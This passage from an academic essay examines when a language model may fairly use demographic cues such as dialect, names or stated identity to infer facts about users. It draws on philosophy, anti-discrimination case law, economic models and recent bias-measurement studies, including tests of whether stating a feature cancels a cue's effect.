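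The usual reply is that the wrong lies in acting on the inference. Basu herself gives a case that seems to support this. Two police officers learn that 92% of the Black residents in an area have open arrest warrants, and each concludes that a Black resident they meet has one. One officer stops the resident. The other does nothing, because he knows that his colleagues have been using warrants to raise money for the city. Both officers hold the same belief, but only the first seems to deserve blame. Another reason to place the wrong in the action is that people have much less control over their beliefs than over their actions.

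Basu responds with a shop's security guard who believes that a customer stole a handbag that is actually hers. He dislikes his employer, so he lets her go, just as he would have if he had thought her honest. Basu thinks that he still wrongs her, since we care what others think of us, and that he does so even if she never finds out, just as an undiscovered affair wrongs a spouse. The comparison is imperfect because an affair is an act rather than a belief. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* defends the opposite view and argues that the belief itself must be separated from everything that normally accompanies it. For example, the guard's belief may result from careless thinking or contempt, either of which could explain why the case seems bad.

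Much of this dispute doesn't need to be settled for a chatbot. Giving a user a lower salary figure or a simpler explanation is already an act, so someone who thinks the wrong lies in the act can object to it without deciding whether the model has beliefs. The dispute would matter if the model computed an estimate of a user's background and never used it. If only acts can wrong people, that estimate wrongs nobody. Even if Basu is right about waiters and guards, we would need a further argument to show that a number inside a program can wrong someone as a person's opinion can.

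### Gendler's dilemma

Gendler's own concern is how knowing such statistics burdens people. Someone who lives in a racially divided society and rejects that division can either fail to learn the base rates and so reason badly, or learn them and acquire automatic associations that they reject and must work to control. Gendler doesn't claim that learning the statistics means endorsing the associations, but she concludes that nobody in such a society seems able to both reason well and treat people fairly.

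Part of her evidence comes from experiments in which white students talked to a Black or a white experimenter and then named the colours in which words were printed. They did worse after talking to the Black experimenter, especially if an earlier test had shown stronger negative associations with Black people. The researchers thought that suppressing these associations had tired the students. Later research has cast doubt on the general idea that self-control runs down in this way. In 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues tested it in 23 laboratories and found almost no effect.

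*Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* argues that people can avoid the costs, because the mind doesn't activate everything it has stored and people can arrange their surroundings to keep harmful associations inactive. A language model, too, may have learned a statistic that is useful for one question and harmful in another. A model that can report how many surgeons are women doesn't have to use that figure to rate an applicant.

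Gendler also discusses a study in which Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people about insurance premiums. Participants tended to accept higher premiums for riskier neighbourhoods until they learned that the risk was correlated with race. Many then refused to consider the risk at all. Gendler suggests that someone could instead consider the statistics and then decide, for fairness, to discount them when setting a price. Two courts have required something similar for statistics about sex.

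### Two cases about true generalisations

In *City of Los Angeles, Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered a pension plan that took 14.84% more from women's pay than from men's. The plan paid retired men and women the same monthly amount, and women cost it more because they live longer on average. The Court accepted that women as a group cost the plan more, but held that the higher contributions violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against any *individual* because of sex. Many women die younger than the average man, and they too had paid the higher rate. The Court reasoned that a true generalisation about women was not a sufficient reason to disadvantage a woman it did not fit.

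The Court was interpreting one employment statute, and it limited its ruling further. It said an employer could still set aside equal contributions for each worker and let retirees use that money to buy whatever pension it would cover on the open market. It also reversed an order to refund the women's past contributions. In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), the Court extended the rule to an employer's plan that collected equal contributions but paid women smaller monthly pensions.

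A 2004 European Union directive generally barred insurers from charging men and women different premiums, but let member states make an exception where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. In *Test-Achats* (2011), which began with a challenge by a Belgian consumer organisation, the EU's Court of Justice held that this exception was invalid from 21 December 2012. The Court reasoned narrowly that the directive treated men and women as being in comparable situations and aimed at equal premiums, and that an exception with no end date would defeat that aim. This made the exception incompatible with the equality provisions of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court did not hold that every use of statistics about sex is discriminatory.

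The European Commission's guidelines on the judgment still allow insurers to charge more for cars with powerful engines, even if men are more likely to drive them, provided that engine size is a risk factor in its own right. This is close to the rule that a cue may affect a response only through a legitimate feature. Neither judgment concerns dialect or forbids anyone to believe the statistics, but they show that a legal system can accept a generalisation as true and still forbid some people to act on it.

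### Expectations that come true

A generalisation can also be true partly because people act on it. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury, 1993) models employers who can't observe whether an applicant has acquired the skills for a job. Two groups have the same abilities and the same training costs. The employers see only an imperfect test result, so they also consider what share of the applicant's group they expect to be trained.

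The following figures are invented. Of the trained applicants, 40% clearly pass the test and 60% get an unclear result. Of the untrained, 20% get an unclear result and 80% clearly fail. An employer hires anyone who is more likely than not to be trained. Getting the job is worth £10,000, and in both groups training costs less than £8,000 for 70% of people and less than £4,000 for 20%.

Suppose employers expect 70% of the first group to be trained. An applicant from this group with an unclear result then has an 87.5% chance of being trained, so employers hire everyone who doesn't clearly fail. Training raises a person's chance of getting the job from 20% to 100%, so the training is worth £8,000, and 70% of the group train.

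Now suppose employers expect only 20% of the second group to be trained. Someone in that group with an unclear result then has about a 43% chance of being trained, so employers hire only people who clearly pass. Training raises a person's chance of the job from 0 to 40%, which makes training worth £4,000, and at that value 20% of the group train. The employers were right about both groups, although the groups differed only in what employers expected of them.

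This is a problem for the evidential view because Good's theorem assumes that the choice of response doesn't affect the unknown fact, and here the employers' hiring policy affects how many people train. Phelps's model can't account for this effect because it takes the group averages as given. A single small employer couldn't change the outcome by ignoring group membership, but a language model that thousands of employers use to screen applicants might. Forcing employers to hire equally from both groups wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Coate and Loury show that such a policy sometimes corrects the false impression of a difference in ability, but can also lead employers to set such a low standard for the second group that its members still have little reason to train.

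### Condemning a judgement and making it

Most people seem to think such inferences are wrong, at least when someone else makes them. In *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018) told 199 people that a man and a woman had each performed surgery. The participants rated "Person X", who said the man was more likely to be a doctor. This follows from Bayes' rule if more doctors are men and some nurses perform minor surgery. But 93% of the participants said the two were equally likely to be doctors, and their average rating of Person X's fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence was 2.3 out of 7.

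When Cao and colleagues asked other people for probabilities, the answers depended on sex. Participants judged which of two hospital workers, a man and a woman, was the doctor and which was the nurse. On average, they gave the man an 86% probability of being the doctor if they learned that he had performed surgery, and the woman 78% if they learned that she had. Bayes' rule, applied to their own estimates, gave 88% and 72%.

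In the last experiment, 348 people did both tasks. They first estimated the probability that someone who had spoken to air traffic control was the pilot rather than the flight attendant, averaging 90% for men and 68% for women. They then rated Person X on the surgery question, averaging 3.3, below the neutral score of 4. Even those who gave Person X the lowest possible ratings had tended to judge the man more likely to be the pilot.

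Cao and colleagues point out that this may not be hypocrisy, because either a sexist or a statistician could say what Person X said, and participants may reasonably have thought a sexist more likely. Ratings were close to neutral when Person X made the same kind of judgement about butchers, firefighters or construction workers, so people don't seem to object to every inference from sex.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) repeated the experiments with two older models, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025. Each model gave 840 responses in the version that combined both tasks. GPT-4o's median rating of Person X was 2 on all four scales. Claude's was 1, and it rated the statement's fairness and justness at 1 every time. In a separate test with imaginary money, Claude gave Person X nothing for the statistical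 judgement and 15 cents for the egalitarian one, while GPT-4o gave about 15 cents for either.

Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models condemn others for reasoning as the models themselves do. Ceiling effects in their data make this doubtful. When asked about surgery, the models said in at least 99% of trials that no nurses perform it. If no nurses perform surgery, the likelihood ratio is infinite, so anyone who has performed surgery must be the doctor, whatever the base rate for their sex. On the models' own figures, then, the man and the woman are equally likely to be doctors, and Person X is wrong to think otherwise.

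The pilot question has the same problem, with infinite ratios in 99.0% of GPT-4o's responses and 95.6% of Claude's. Some of the models' final probabilities were below 100%, which is inconsistent with those ratios, but this shows that the models failed to apply Bayes' rule, not that they applied it and then criticised someone else for doing so. A better test would use an activity that both doctors and nurses perform, such as CPR, which Cao and colleagues included in one of their experiments. The ratings are also nearly identical, which makes them more like one respondent's 840 answers than a sample of 840 people.

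Even with a clean demonstration of inconsistency, we wouldn't know which judgement to give up. People might be wrong to condemn Person X, or wrong to let sex affect their own estimates. They could also be right both times, if it is reasonable to hold a probability privately but unkind to announce it. Surveys can show which inferences people resent, which helps to estimate the harm a response would do, but not whether the resentment is justified.

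### One dialect, two inferences

Suppose a user asks a chatbot in Nigerian English how compound interest works. The chatbot could infer that she lives in Nigeria and use naira in its examples. It could also infer that she is bad at mathematics and leave out the formula. Assume for the sake of argument that both inferences have some statistical support.

The objections apply only weakly to the first inference. A wrong guess about the currency does little harm, and she can correct it in a few words. It isn't demeaning to think someone lives in Nigeria, and the model's answer won't change where she lives. The dialect is also like the witness to the bus accident, because someone from another country would probably have written differently. But one objection remains, because a Nigerian who has lived in London for thirty years may get answers in naira every time, and may be tired of people assuming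 she lives somewhere else. If so, the model should give more weight to anything she says about where she lives.

Nearly all of these objections apply to the second inference. The dialect is more like the blue company's share of the buses, since she would write in the same dialect however good she was at mathematics. The inference is wrong about every able person who writes that way, and they may never learn that the model left anything out. Anyone who believes in doxastic wronging will say that thinking less of her already wrongs her, while those who think the wrong lies in the act can object that the model left out the formula. If she keeps getting simpler explanations, she may also learn less, which would make the generalisation more accurate. The two court cases don't settle the matter, though an employer who used such a guess to reject her might face a claim of discrimination based on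 national origin.

The model can also do without the guess about her ability more easily than the guess about where she lives. Her dialect may be the only clue in her question to where she lives, but how she frames the question and what she asks next will be far better evidence of her mathematical ability than her dialect is.

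## Whether stating the feature outright cancels the cue

A woman who writes in Nigerian English can tell a chatbot that she lives in London. If her dialect affected the currency in its answers only by suggesting that she lived in Nigeria, it should now have almost no effect, and she should get answers in pounds. If she still gets naira, the chatbot's estimate of her country can't be the whole explanation. This test can show whether a cue works as evidence for the feature that supposedly justifies using it, which a difference in answers between dialects can't show on its own.

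The test also separates the four positions. A supporter of invariance objects to naira even before she names her city. The evidential view and the view that a cue may act only through a legitimate feature both allow naira until she names her city, then require the model to switch. Philosophers who think that group inferences can wrong people would probably add that guessing is worse after she has given the answer, because it amounts to not taking her word for it.

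### Four versions of one prompt

The full design uses four versions of each prompt, with the cue present or absent and the feature stated or not. The tester measures the effect of the cue when nobody has stated the feature, then measures it again when somebody has. In the earlier salary example, a chatbot suggested different figures to software engineers who signed themselves John, Seán and Siobhán. Suppose each of them now adds a sentence about where they work, with these invented results:

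| Signature | Country not stated | "I work in Dublin" |
|---|---|---|
| John | $100,000 | €60,000 |
| Seán | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| Siobhán | €57,000 | €57,000 |

The rows for John and Seán show the four versions. The statement removes the whole difference between the two names, as we'd expect if "Seán" had worked as evidence of Ireland. It doesn't change the €3,000 difference between Seán and Siobhán.

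In the conflict variant, the cue and the statement disagree. Suppose Seán writes that he works in Boston. If the model answers in dollars, it has followed the statement, and if it answers in euros, it has followed the name. When he says he works in Dublin, the name and the statement both lead to euros, so the model's answer alone can't show which one it used.

A test of whether a stated feature screens off a name needs both in the same prompt. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* states the user's race and gender in one condition and gives a first name in another. This shows whether the two have similar effects, but not whether the name still has an effect once race and gender are stated.

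Stating the feature can also weaken the cue's effect for other reasons. Any extra sentence might dilute the cue, and an explicit label for race or gender might make the model answer more cautiously. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that label people's demographic groups with prompts that give them culturally typical names. For most models, the share of responses favouring a group, minus the share going against it, was lower with the names. A label can therefore affect a model's answers beyond the information it supplies. A tester could control for dilution by adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as one about how many brothers the user has. If that reduces the cue's effect just as much, screening off isn't the explanation.

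### When part of the effect should remain

Under Bayes' rule, stating a feature makes a cue irrelevant only if the statement is completely certain. Suppose a chatbot's saved profile says that a user lives in the UK. Such profiles are right 95% of the time, and the other 5% belong to Americans. With the earlier figures for spelling, the probability that the user is American should be about 33% if the message contains "color" and 0.3% if it contains "colour".

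Now suppose the user has just written "I live in Leeds", and such statements are right 99.9% of the time. The probability that the user is American stays below 1% with either spelling. If the spelling still changes the model's response, that is much stronger evidence of a fault than in the first case, so testers should have the user state the feature in a recent message if they can.

The statement can also be true but incomplete, as with the Ohio resident who grew up in Leeds. If two users say they are men, and one mentions designing clothes while the other mentions boxing, they should get different book recommendations. The model can treat both as men and still respond to their interests. To test whether it uses the stated gender, the tester needs a question that the statement settles, such as which pronouns to use for the user.

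### Hobbies against a stated identity

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, ran something close to the full design on three small open models from 2024: Google's Gemma 2 9B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 7B. They built 14,000 artificial conversations covering age, gender, race and socioeconomic status. The simulated users introduce themselves, sometimes stating their group, and then ask for advice over six rounds about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. These topics are neutral or stereotypically associated with a group. When the user has stated a group, the stereotypes are always about a different one. For example, a user who says he is a man asks about designing clothes.

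Neplenbroek and colleagues then asked the models about the user both directly, with questions such as "What is my gender?", and indirectly, such as by requesting a social media bio that included the user's pronouns. They counted only answers that explicitly mentioned a group or, for gender, used its pronouns. If a model just kept talking about clothes, that would not count as calling the user a woman.

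The effect is clearest in Gemma's indirect answers about gender. The table gives the share of these answers that mentioned only the stereotyped gender at the end of the conversation. The neutral column is calculated from the published shares and changes.

| Stereotypes | User's stated gender | Neutral topics | Stereotypical topics | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | Not stated | 20.4% | 40.2% | +19.8 |
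| Female | Male | 0.6% | 8.6% | +8.0 |
| Female | Non-binary | 13.5% | 26.3% | +12.8 |
| Male | Not stated | 19.8% | 34.6% | +14.8 |
| Male | Female | 0.0% | 7.8% | +7.8 |
| Male | Non-binary | 3.1% | 23.4% | +20.3 |

When the user had stated a gender, the stereotypes raised these shares by 7.8 to 20.3 points. (The paper's text gives the increase as 7.8% to 26.3%, but 26.3% is the share after the increase.) Saying "I'm a man" reduced the effect of female stereotypes by more than half, but saying "I'm a non-binary person" made the effect of male stereotypes larger than it was when the user stated no gender.

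Even the reduction for men is less reassuring than it seems, because the share of female answers started near zero, where a modest cue would barely move it. When users stated no gender, female stereotypes multiplied the odds of a female answer by about 2.6. The same multiplier would have raised the share for users who said they were men from 0.6% to about 1.6%, but it rose to 8.6%. The comparison is rough because these are shares of answers, not the model's own probabilities. Still, any noticeable change is hard to defend, since people are rarely wrong about their own gender and a hobby is weak evidence against what they say.

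The other models' behaviour changed less. When a user had said she was a woman, male stereotypes raised the share of Llama's indirect answers that mentioned only men by 2.9 points, to 6.1%. Gemma was the only model whose indirect answers consistently moved towards the stereotyped gender.

Direct answers hardly ever named the stereotyped group, but stereotypical topics still affected them. Among users who had said they were Black, Gemma correctly answered the direct question about race for 71.6% after neutral conversations, but for only 18.0% after conversations with stereotypically Hispanic topics. It never called those users Hispanic, and a test that counted only wrong answers would have missed this drop.

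### Stating an occupation

In other cases, the demographic group is itself the cue that may indicate something else about the person. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied how a stated gender, race or income affects a model's internal signal of the user's expertise. They tested two small Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B, all from 2024, on 2,000 work questions covering 20 occupations. One set of prompts ended with a phrase like "For reference, I'm a woman", and another added the user's occupation, as in "and I'm a developer".

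To find the signal, they averaged the difference between a model's activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and its activations for a beginner's sentences. They then measured how far each prompt's activations lay in that direction. Pushing the activations further in that direction made the answers harder to read, as one would expect if the model were writing for an expert.

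The signal varied between groups when the prompt gave only demographic information. Adding a relevant occupation usually raised the signal and reduced these differences in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, which is consistent with screening off. Adding one often had the opposite effect in Gemma-2-9B. The reading level of the answers varied much less with race or gender, although it did vary with income.

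Fuentes and Mueller call a demographic attribute irrelevant if it should not change a rational assessor's estimate of expertise once profession and education are held constant. The prompts without an occupation hold neither constant, so a difference on those prompts is not necessarily bias by this definition. If more men than women work in an occupation, a user's gender is weak evidence of whether they work in it, though the technical question they ask is probably much better evidence. Even the prompts with an occupation leave out education. A developer who mentions a low income may have less education or experience, so it isn't obvious that the model should ignore income.

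A second experiment comes closer to the definition because its résumés give the candidate's experience and education. The researchers put names associated with Black or white men or women on 111 résumés for an IT job. Gemma-2-9B would have hired 78% of the Black women and men, 77% of the white women and 80% of the white men. None of the three models showed a significant gap, although the margins of error for Gemma-2-9B were about eight points either way. According to the paper's main text, the internal signals still differed between groups in this task, but the appendix reports no significant differences in them.

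### Readings from inside the model

These studies often find larger effects inside a model than in its answers. Neplenbroek and colleagues used a *probe*, a small classifier trained here to predict a user's race from the model's activations. When users had said they were white and then discussed stereotypically Asian topics, the probe classified them as Asian 68% of the time in Gemma. Gemma's indirect answers mentioned Asian people and no other group in 1.8% of cases. This second figure comes from a keyword count, which may miss some of the effect because Gemma sometimes suggested a Lunar New Year festival to an Asian user without naming a group, but the gap is still very large.

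One explanation is that the model infers the wrong race and mostly keeps that inference out of its answers. Another is that the probe detects the topic. The researchers trained it on short introductions that mentioned no hobbies, then applied it to the end of long conversations about hobbies. Its perfect accuracy on the introductions does not guarantee that it still tracks the user's identity at the end of those conversations.

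The probe's categories can also make a contradiction look more serious than it is. In Llama, male stereotypes led the probe to classify users as male 38.6% of the time when they had said they were women, but only 10.9% of the time when they had stated no gender. These percentages don't measure the strength of the cue on the same scale, because the probe also had a "no information" category, which covered most conversations without a stated gender. Once a user states a gender, that category no longer fits naturally, and the probe assigns more conversations to one gender or another. The gap therefore doesn't establish that saying one is a woman makes Llama more likely to treat the user as a man, which would be an odd effect.

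Yan and colleagues point out that a successful probe shows that information about a user can be recovered from the activations, not that it affects the answer. Changing the activations is a better test. Neplenbroek and colleagues used the probe's weights to push each model towards the group the user had stated, and the answers then named that group more often. When the user had stated nothing, they pushed the models towards "no information", but the indirect answers generally mentioned the stereotyped group more often. Changing the activations with the probe's weights could therefore influence the answers, but it did not reliably stop the models from guessing the user's group.

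A signal that can change a model's decision may not be what the model normally uses to make it. In the hiring experiment, pushing Llama away from the expertise direction cut its hiring rate from 95% to 41%. Yet without that push, the candidates it rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. A large push can change many things about a model's processing, so researchers also need to check that the signal varies with the model's answers when they don't intervene.

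Telling the model to ignore demographics is no substitute for stating the feature, because the instruction gives the model no information about the user. Yan and colleagues tested such an instruction on conversations that combined cues to two of race, gender and age. For each pair of attributes, the instruction moved Mistral-7B's film recommendations slightly *towards* the cue for one of them.

### Employers who learn more

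Economists use a similar test to distinguish statistical discrimination from dislike. If employers follow Phelps's formula, better information about applicants should narrow the gap between groups. An employer who dislikes a group has no such reason to treat its members better after reading a more detailed CV.

But the test doesn't show whether the employer's beliefs about the groups are true. In the earlier example, a better test narrowed the gap between two applicants with the same score from 5 points to 2, and it would have done the same if the employer had been wrong about the group averages. Better information reduces reliance on a stereotype whether it is true or false, and so reduces the harm a false one does.

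In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had 29 language models choose between artificial candidates for 177 occupations. The profiles stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status. Models further trained to follow human norms and preferences chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

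Some profiles omitted work experience, which would have shown the candidate's general skills. For these profiles, the models imposed an additional penalty of about 5% to 7% on women, Black candidates and disabled candidates. Wang, Shen and Thaler compared ten models before and after the further training and found that the training had introduced these penalties.

This resembles how an employer fills gaps in a CV with assumptions about a group. For disabled candidates it fits Phelps's formula, since the missing information makes an existing disadvantage worse. It fits less well for women and Black candidates, who were ahead on average. Supplying their work experience increased their lead, whereas the formula predicts that better information would shrink the difference.

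A different kind of inference might explain the lead. The models gave all three groups more credit for the same general skills. An employer might do the same because they think someone who overcame more obstacles to gain a qualification must be more capable. Additional information could then widen a gap even though the employer uses group membership only as evidence. Wang, Shen and Thaler don't know whether the models' beliefs about the groups are accurate, and write that the pattern "could be rational inference or harmful bias".

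Researchers should also be careful about how they remove information. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) compares sets of names on a complete résumé and on a version that omits three of the required qualifications. A recruiter might conclude from the second version that the applicant lacks those qualifications, rather than remain unsure whether the applicant has them. Researchers who want to test how a model handles uncertainty could say in the prompt that part of the application is missing.

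### A name in an otherwise identical text

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. The models read 211 short biographical texts in which only the first name changed, and answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the person, such as whether the person seemed intelligent, lazy or worth hiring. Törnberg compared the answers for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic names with those for white names.

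Most of the effects were small. Of the 2,964 comparisons, 116 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The models called people with Black names self-disciplined 6 percentage points less often on average. They called them aggressive only 1.2 points more often, but 18 of the 19 models differed in that direction. That agreement is unlikely to be due to chance, though models that learned from similar text don't provide 19 independent results. On hiring, all 19 models instead favoured Arab and Black names. Törnberg suggests that developers may have overcorrected for a well-known form of discrimination.

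How these results bear on screening off depends on what each text reveals about the person. If a text says that someone gets up at five every morning to train, a name should add almost nothing about their self-discipline. If it only describes their home town, a supporter of the evidential view could allow the name some weight, provided it predicted the trait. The published averages combine different texts, so they don't separate these cases. To separate them, one could ask people to rate how clearly each text shows whether the person has the trait, then check whether the name matters less where the text is clear.

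A second experiment gave the models short texts in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English. The share of "yes" answers was 77 percentage points lower for the African American versions when the models were asked if the tone was professional, and 69 points lower when they were asked if the speaker was educated. Stating the speaker's education should cancel the dialect's effect on the education question, but it couldn't fully cancel the effect on the tone question, since many people would count dialect as part of tone. If the prompt said that the speaker had a university degree and much of the 69-point gap remained, the dialect would be overriding a stated fact.

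### Larger models and real conversations

No one seems to have published such a conflict test on a current frontier model. Results from the small models in the 2025 study may not hold for larger ones, which are probably better at keeping track of what a user has told them and might also draw stronger conclusions from subtle cues.

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, a follow-up by Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), suggests that such cues are much weaker in real conversations than in artificial ones. They asked Kimi K2.6, a large model from Moonshot AI, to guess seven facts about people from 7,481 of their conversations with chatbots. Kimi did better than always guessing the most common answer on gender (59% compared with 50%) and English proficiency, but not on age, education, marital status, ethnicity or religion.

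The researchers also placed 250 questions about salaries, medical care, benefits, law and politics after real conversations, and tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and the newer Qwen3.6 27B. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the largest gap between any two groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Recommendations could differ by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice much better than the user's demographic group did. Stating the user's gender would therefore probably leave most of this variation in place. A more useful test would be to state the user's job, experience and city, then check whether an earlier conversation about travel still changed the recommended salary.

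## Whether different cues to the same feature have the same effect

A first name, a dialect and a line in a saved profile can all suggest the same fact about a user. If a model answers differently because it has inferred that fact, these cues should have similar effects. Stating the fact outright can show whether one cue has an effect beyond that of the fact itself, but researchers need to compare several cues to test whether they work through the same inference.

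Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, write down what an ideal model would do with a cue to the user's country. It would take the answers suited to each country and average them, weighting each by the probability that the user comes from there. For a feature that a user either has or lacks, this implies

shift = (P(feature | cue) − P(feature)) × D

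The shift is how much the average answer changes when someone adds the cue. D is the difference between the answers the model would give to users with and without the feature. The bracket depends on the cue, and D depends on the question.

In the ambulance example, British wording, with a likelihood ratio of 30, raised the probability that a user was in the UK from 10% to 77%. Suppose a phone number in the British format has a ratio of 300 and signing off with "cheers" has a ratio of 3. Starting from the same 10%, the phone number would raise the probability to 97% and "cheers" would raise it to 25%. If the model quotes prices in pounds to every user identified as being in the UK and to nobody else, D is 100 percentage points. The share of answers in pounds should then rise by 67 points for the wording, 87 for the phone number and 15 for "cheers". On a question where D is half as large, all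 three shifts should halve.

The shifts that two cues produce should therefore have a correlation close to 1 across questions, even if one cue is much weaker than the other. If the model reacts to the wording itself, the correlation need not be this high.

Different cues to the same feature may have different effects for innocent reasons. "Siobhán" suggests a woman as well as Ireland, so it may have effects that an Irish phone number doesn't. A model that always gives its single best answer may also ignore a weak cue but change its answer when the cue is strong.

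### Four cues to race

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues tested whether cues are interchangeable in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They took 501 questions from *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025). In these questions, users ask whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether someone has broken the law. The researchers varied the symptoms, jobs and cities to produce 14,440 questions, each of which can be answered with yes or no or with a dollar amount.

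They then added four kinds of cue to the user's race, three of which also indicated gender:

- a first name, from one of three lists that hardly overlap
- an explicit label, such as "User is a Black male"
- an earlier chatbot conversation by someone from the group, from one of two datasets
- a rewrite of the question in African American Vernacular English (AAVE)

This produced 14.8 million prompts, which they gave to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 is a frontier model from December 2025, and they ran it without its reasoning mode. For each question, they subtracted the answer without a cue from the average answer with the cue. They calculated how closely the shifts from different cues correlated across questions. The table gives the averages for race.

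| Shifts compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same race, two lists of names | 0.99 |
| Same race, conversations from two datasets | 0.92 |
| Same race, names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Same race, conversations and other kinds of cue | 0.70 |
| Same race, dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |
| Different races, same kind of cue | 0.98 |
| Same race, different kinds of cue | 0.66 |

Changing the kind of cue therefore altered the pattern of answers more than changing the user's race did. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that models respond to particular signals rather than to a stable category such as "Black user".

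The low correlations count against the assumption that a model has one way of treating Black users that any cue will reveal. They don't show that the models fail at legitimate inferences, because the researchers chose questions on which race and gender should make no difference, so D should be zero for all of them. If a model inferred race perfectly and then properly ignored it, only the wording of the cues would shift its answers, and there would be no reason to expect those shifts to agree. The same model might treat every cue to a user's country consistently when the answer depended on the country.

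### Shared baselines and shared wording

The correlations are also hard to interpret because every shift is measured from the same baseline. Suppose a model would answer "yes" to a question half the time, whatever the cue, but happens to answer "no" when asked without a cue. Every cue will then seem to have made "yes" more likely, or less likely if the answer without a cue happens to be "yes". The shifts will therefore correlate even though none of the cues had an effect.

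We can calculate how strong this effect could be. Each list has 100 names for each race, so the average answer with a name has about a hundredth of the random variance of the answer without a cue. If no cue had any effect and all the variation were random, the correlation between two lists would be 1 ÷ (1 + 1/100), or about 0.99. Each question has only one AAVE version, so the answer to it has as much random variance as the answer without a cue. The correlation between AAVE and a list of names would then be 1 ÷ √(1.01 × 2), or about 0.70.

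The 0.99 correlation between name lists is therefore weak evidence that names have a consistent effect, and some of the gap between dialect and the other cues may come from averaging over fewer prompts. But noise can't explain all the differences between cues. The researchers also used 100 conversations for each race, so if neither conversations nor names had an effect, the two should also correlate at about 0.99. Conversations correlated with the other kinds of cue at only about 0.70 on average, so they probably change the answers in a way the other cues don't.

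Names and labels also both appear in a line that begins "[MEMORY: User". If a model answers differently whenever it has any stored fact about the user, this shared format would raise the correlation between them. Testing a neutral memory, such as a note that the user prefers short answers, would show how much of the 0.84 comes from the format. Alternatively, researchers could subtract the answer with a White cue from the answer with a Black cue of the same kind, then correlate these differences across cues. The subtraction would cancel out both the baseline and the shared format.

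*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek et al., 2026) compares six cues across seven models, using 1,666 questions and about 10.5 million responses. It reports correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues, but these don't show that the cues have similar effects, because they are correlations between the models' answers and not between the shifts each cue caused in those answers. Most of the variation in the answers comes from the questions. A model that recommends a doctor for chest pain but not for hiccups will do so with almost any cue, so the correlation would be high even if the cues had unrelated effects.

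Weeber and colleagues also found that different cues gave different results when they compared demographic groups across 24 combinations of a task and an attribute (age, gender or race). Names in the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, produced a significant difference between groups in only one combination. Explicit statements in the user's message did so in 20. Real conversations did so in nine, and another cue produced exactly the same differences in only two of those nine.

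They suggest that a model may take an explicit statement as a request to use the information. This would be reasonable for some messages. Somebody who writes "I'm 62" before asking about a sore knee probably wants an answer for a 62-year-old, while someone whose name was popular 62 years ago has made no such request. A model could reasonably respond more to the statement even if it were equally sure of the user's age in both cases. The prediction therefore works best for cues that users give incidentally.

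### When two cues point in opposite directions

Comparing Black and White users under each cue avoids most of the problems with the baseline. Tonneau and colleagues divided the average answer for Black users by the average for White users, so a ratio above 1 means Black users received higher salary figures or more "yes" answers. They had no distinctively White dialect to use, so for dialect they used the original question in Standard American English as the comparison.

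Each model's results on each task were analysed separately, which gave nine sets. In eight of them, at least one cue favoured Black users while another favoured White users, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two ratios didn't overlap. The same kind of reversal occurred for gender in eight of the nine sets. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, the ratio for race ranged from 0.959 to 1.024 depending on the cue. A researcher who used only one cue could therefore have concluded that the model favoured Black users or that it favoured White users, depending on which cue they chose.

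Some of these reversals are small. For GPT-5.2's salary advice, the ratios for race ranged from 0.999 to 1.018. With average recommendations of around $90,000, a ratio of 0.999 is a difference of about $90. The study has so many prompts that differences of this size can be statistically significant, and with up to eight sources of cues, there are up to 28 pairs that could show a reversal. A single cue disagreed with the majority of the cues about the direction of the difference, or about whether there was one, in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. These rates are a better measure of the practical problem than whether any pair shows a reversal.

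If two cues both raise the probability that a user is Black, the bracket in the formula is positive for both, so the weaker cue should produce a smaller shift in the same direction. A true reversal therefore means that at least one of the cues affects the answer in some other way.

### Whether the model guesses the user's race

Tonneau and colleagues propose two explanations for the disagreements. The first is that models associate some cues with a group more strongly than others. To measure this, they gave the models the same prompts again and asked whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. The table gives the share of users with Black cues whom each model identified as Black.

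| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| AAVE | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Names, depending on the list | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

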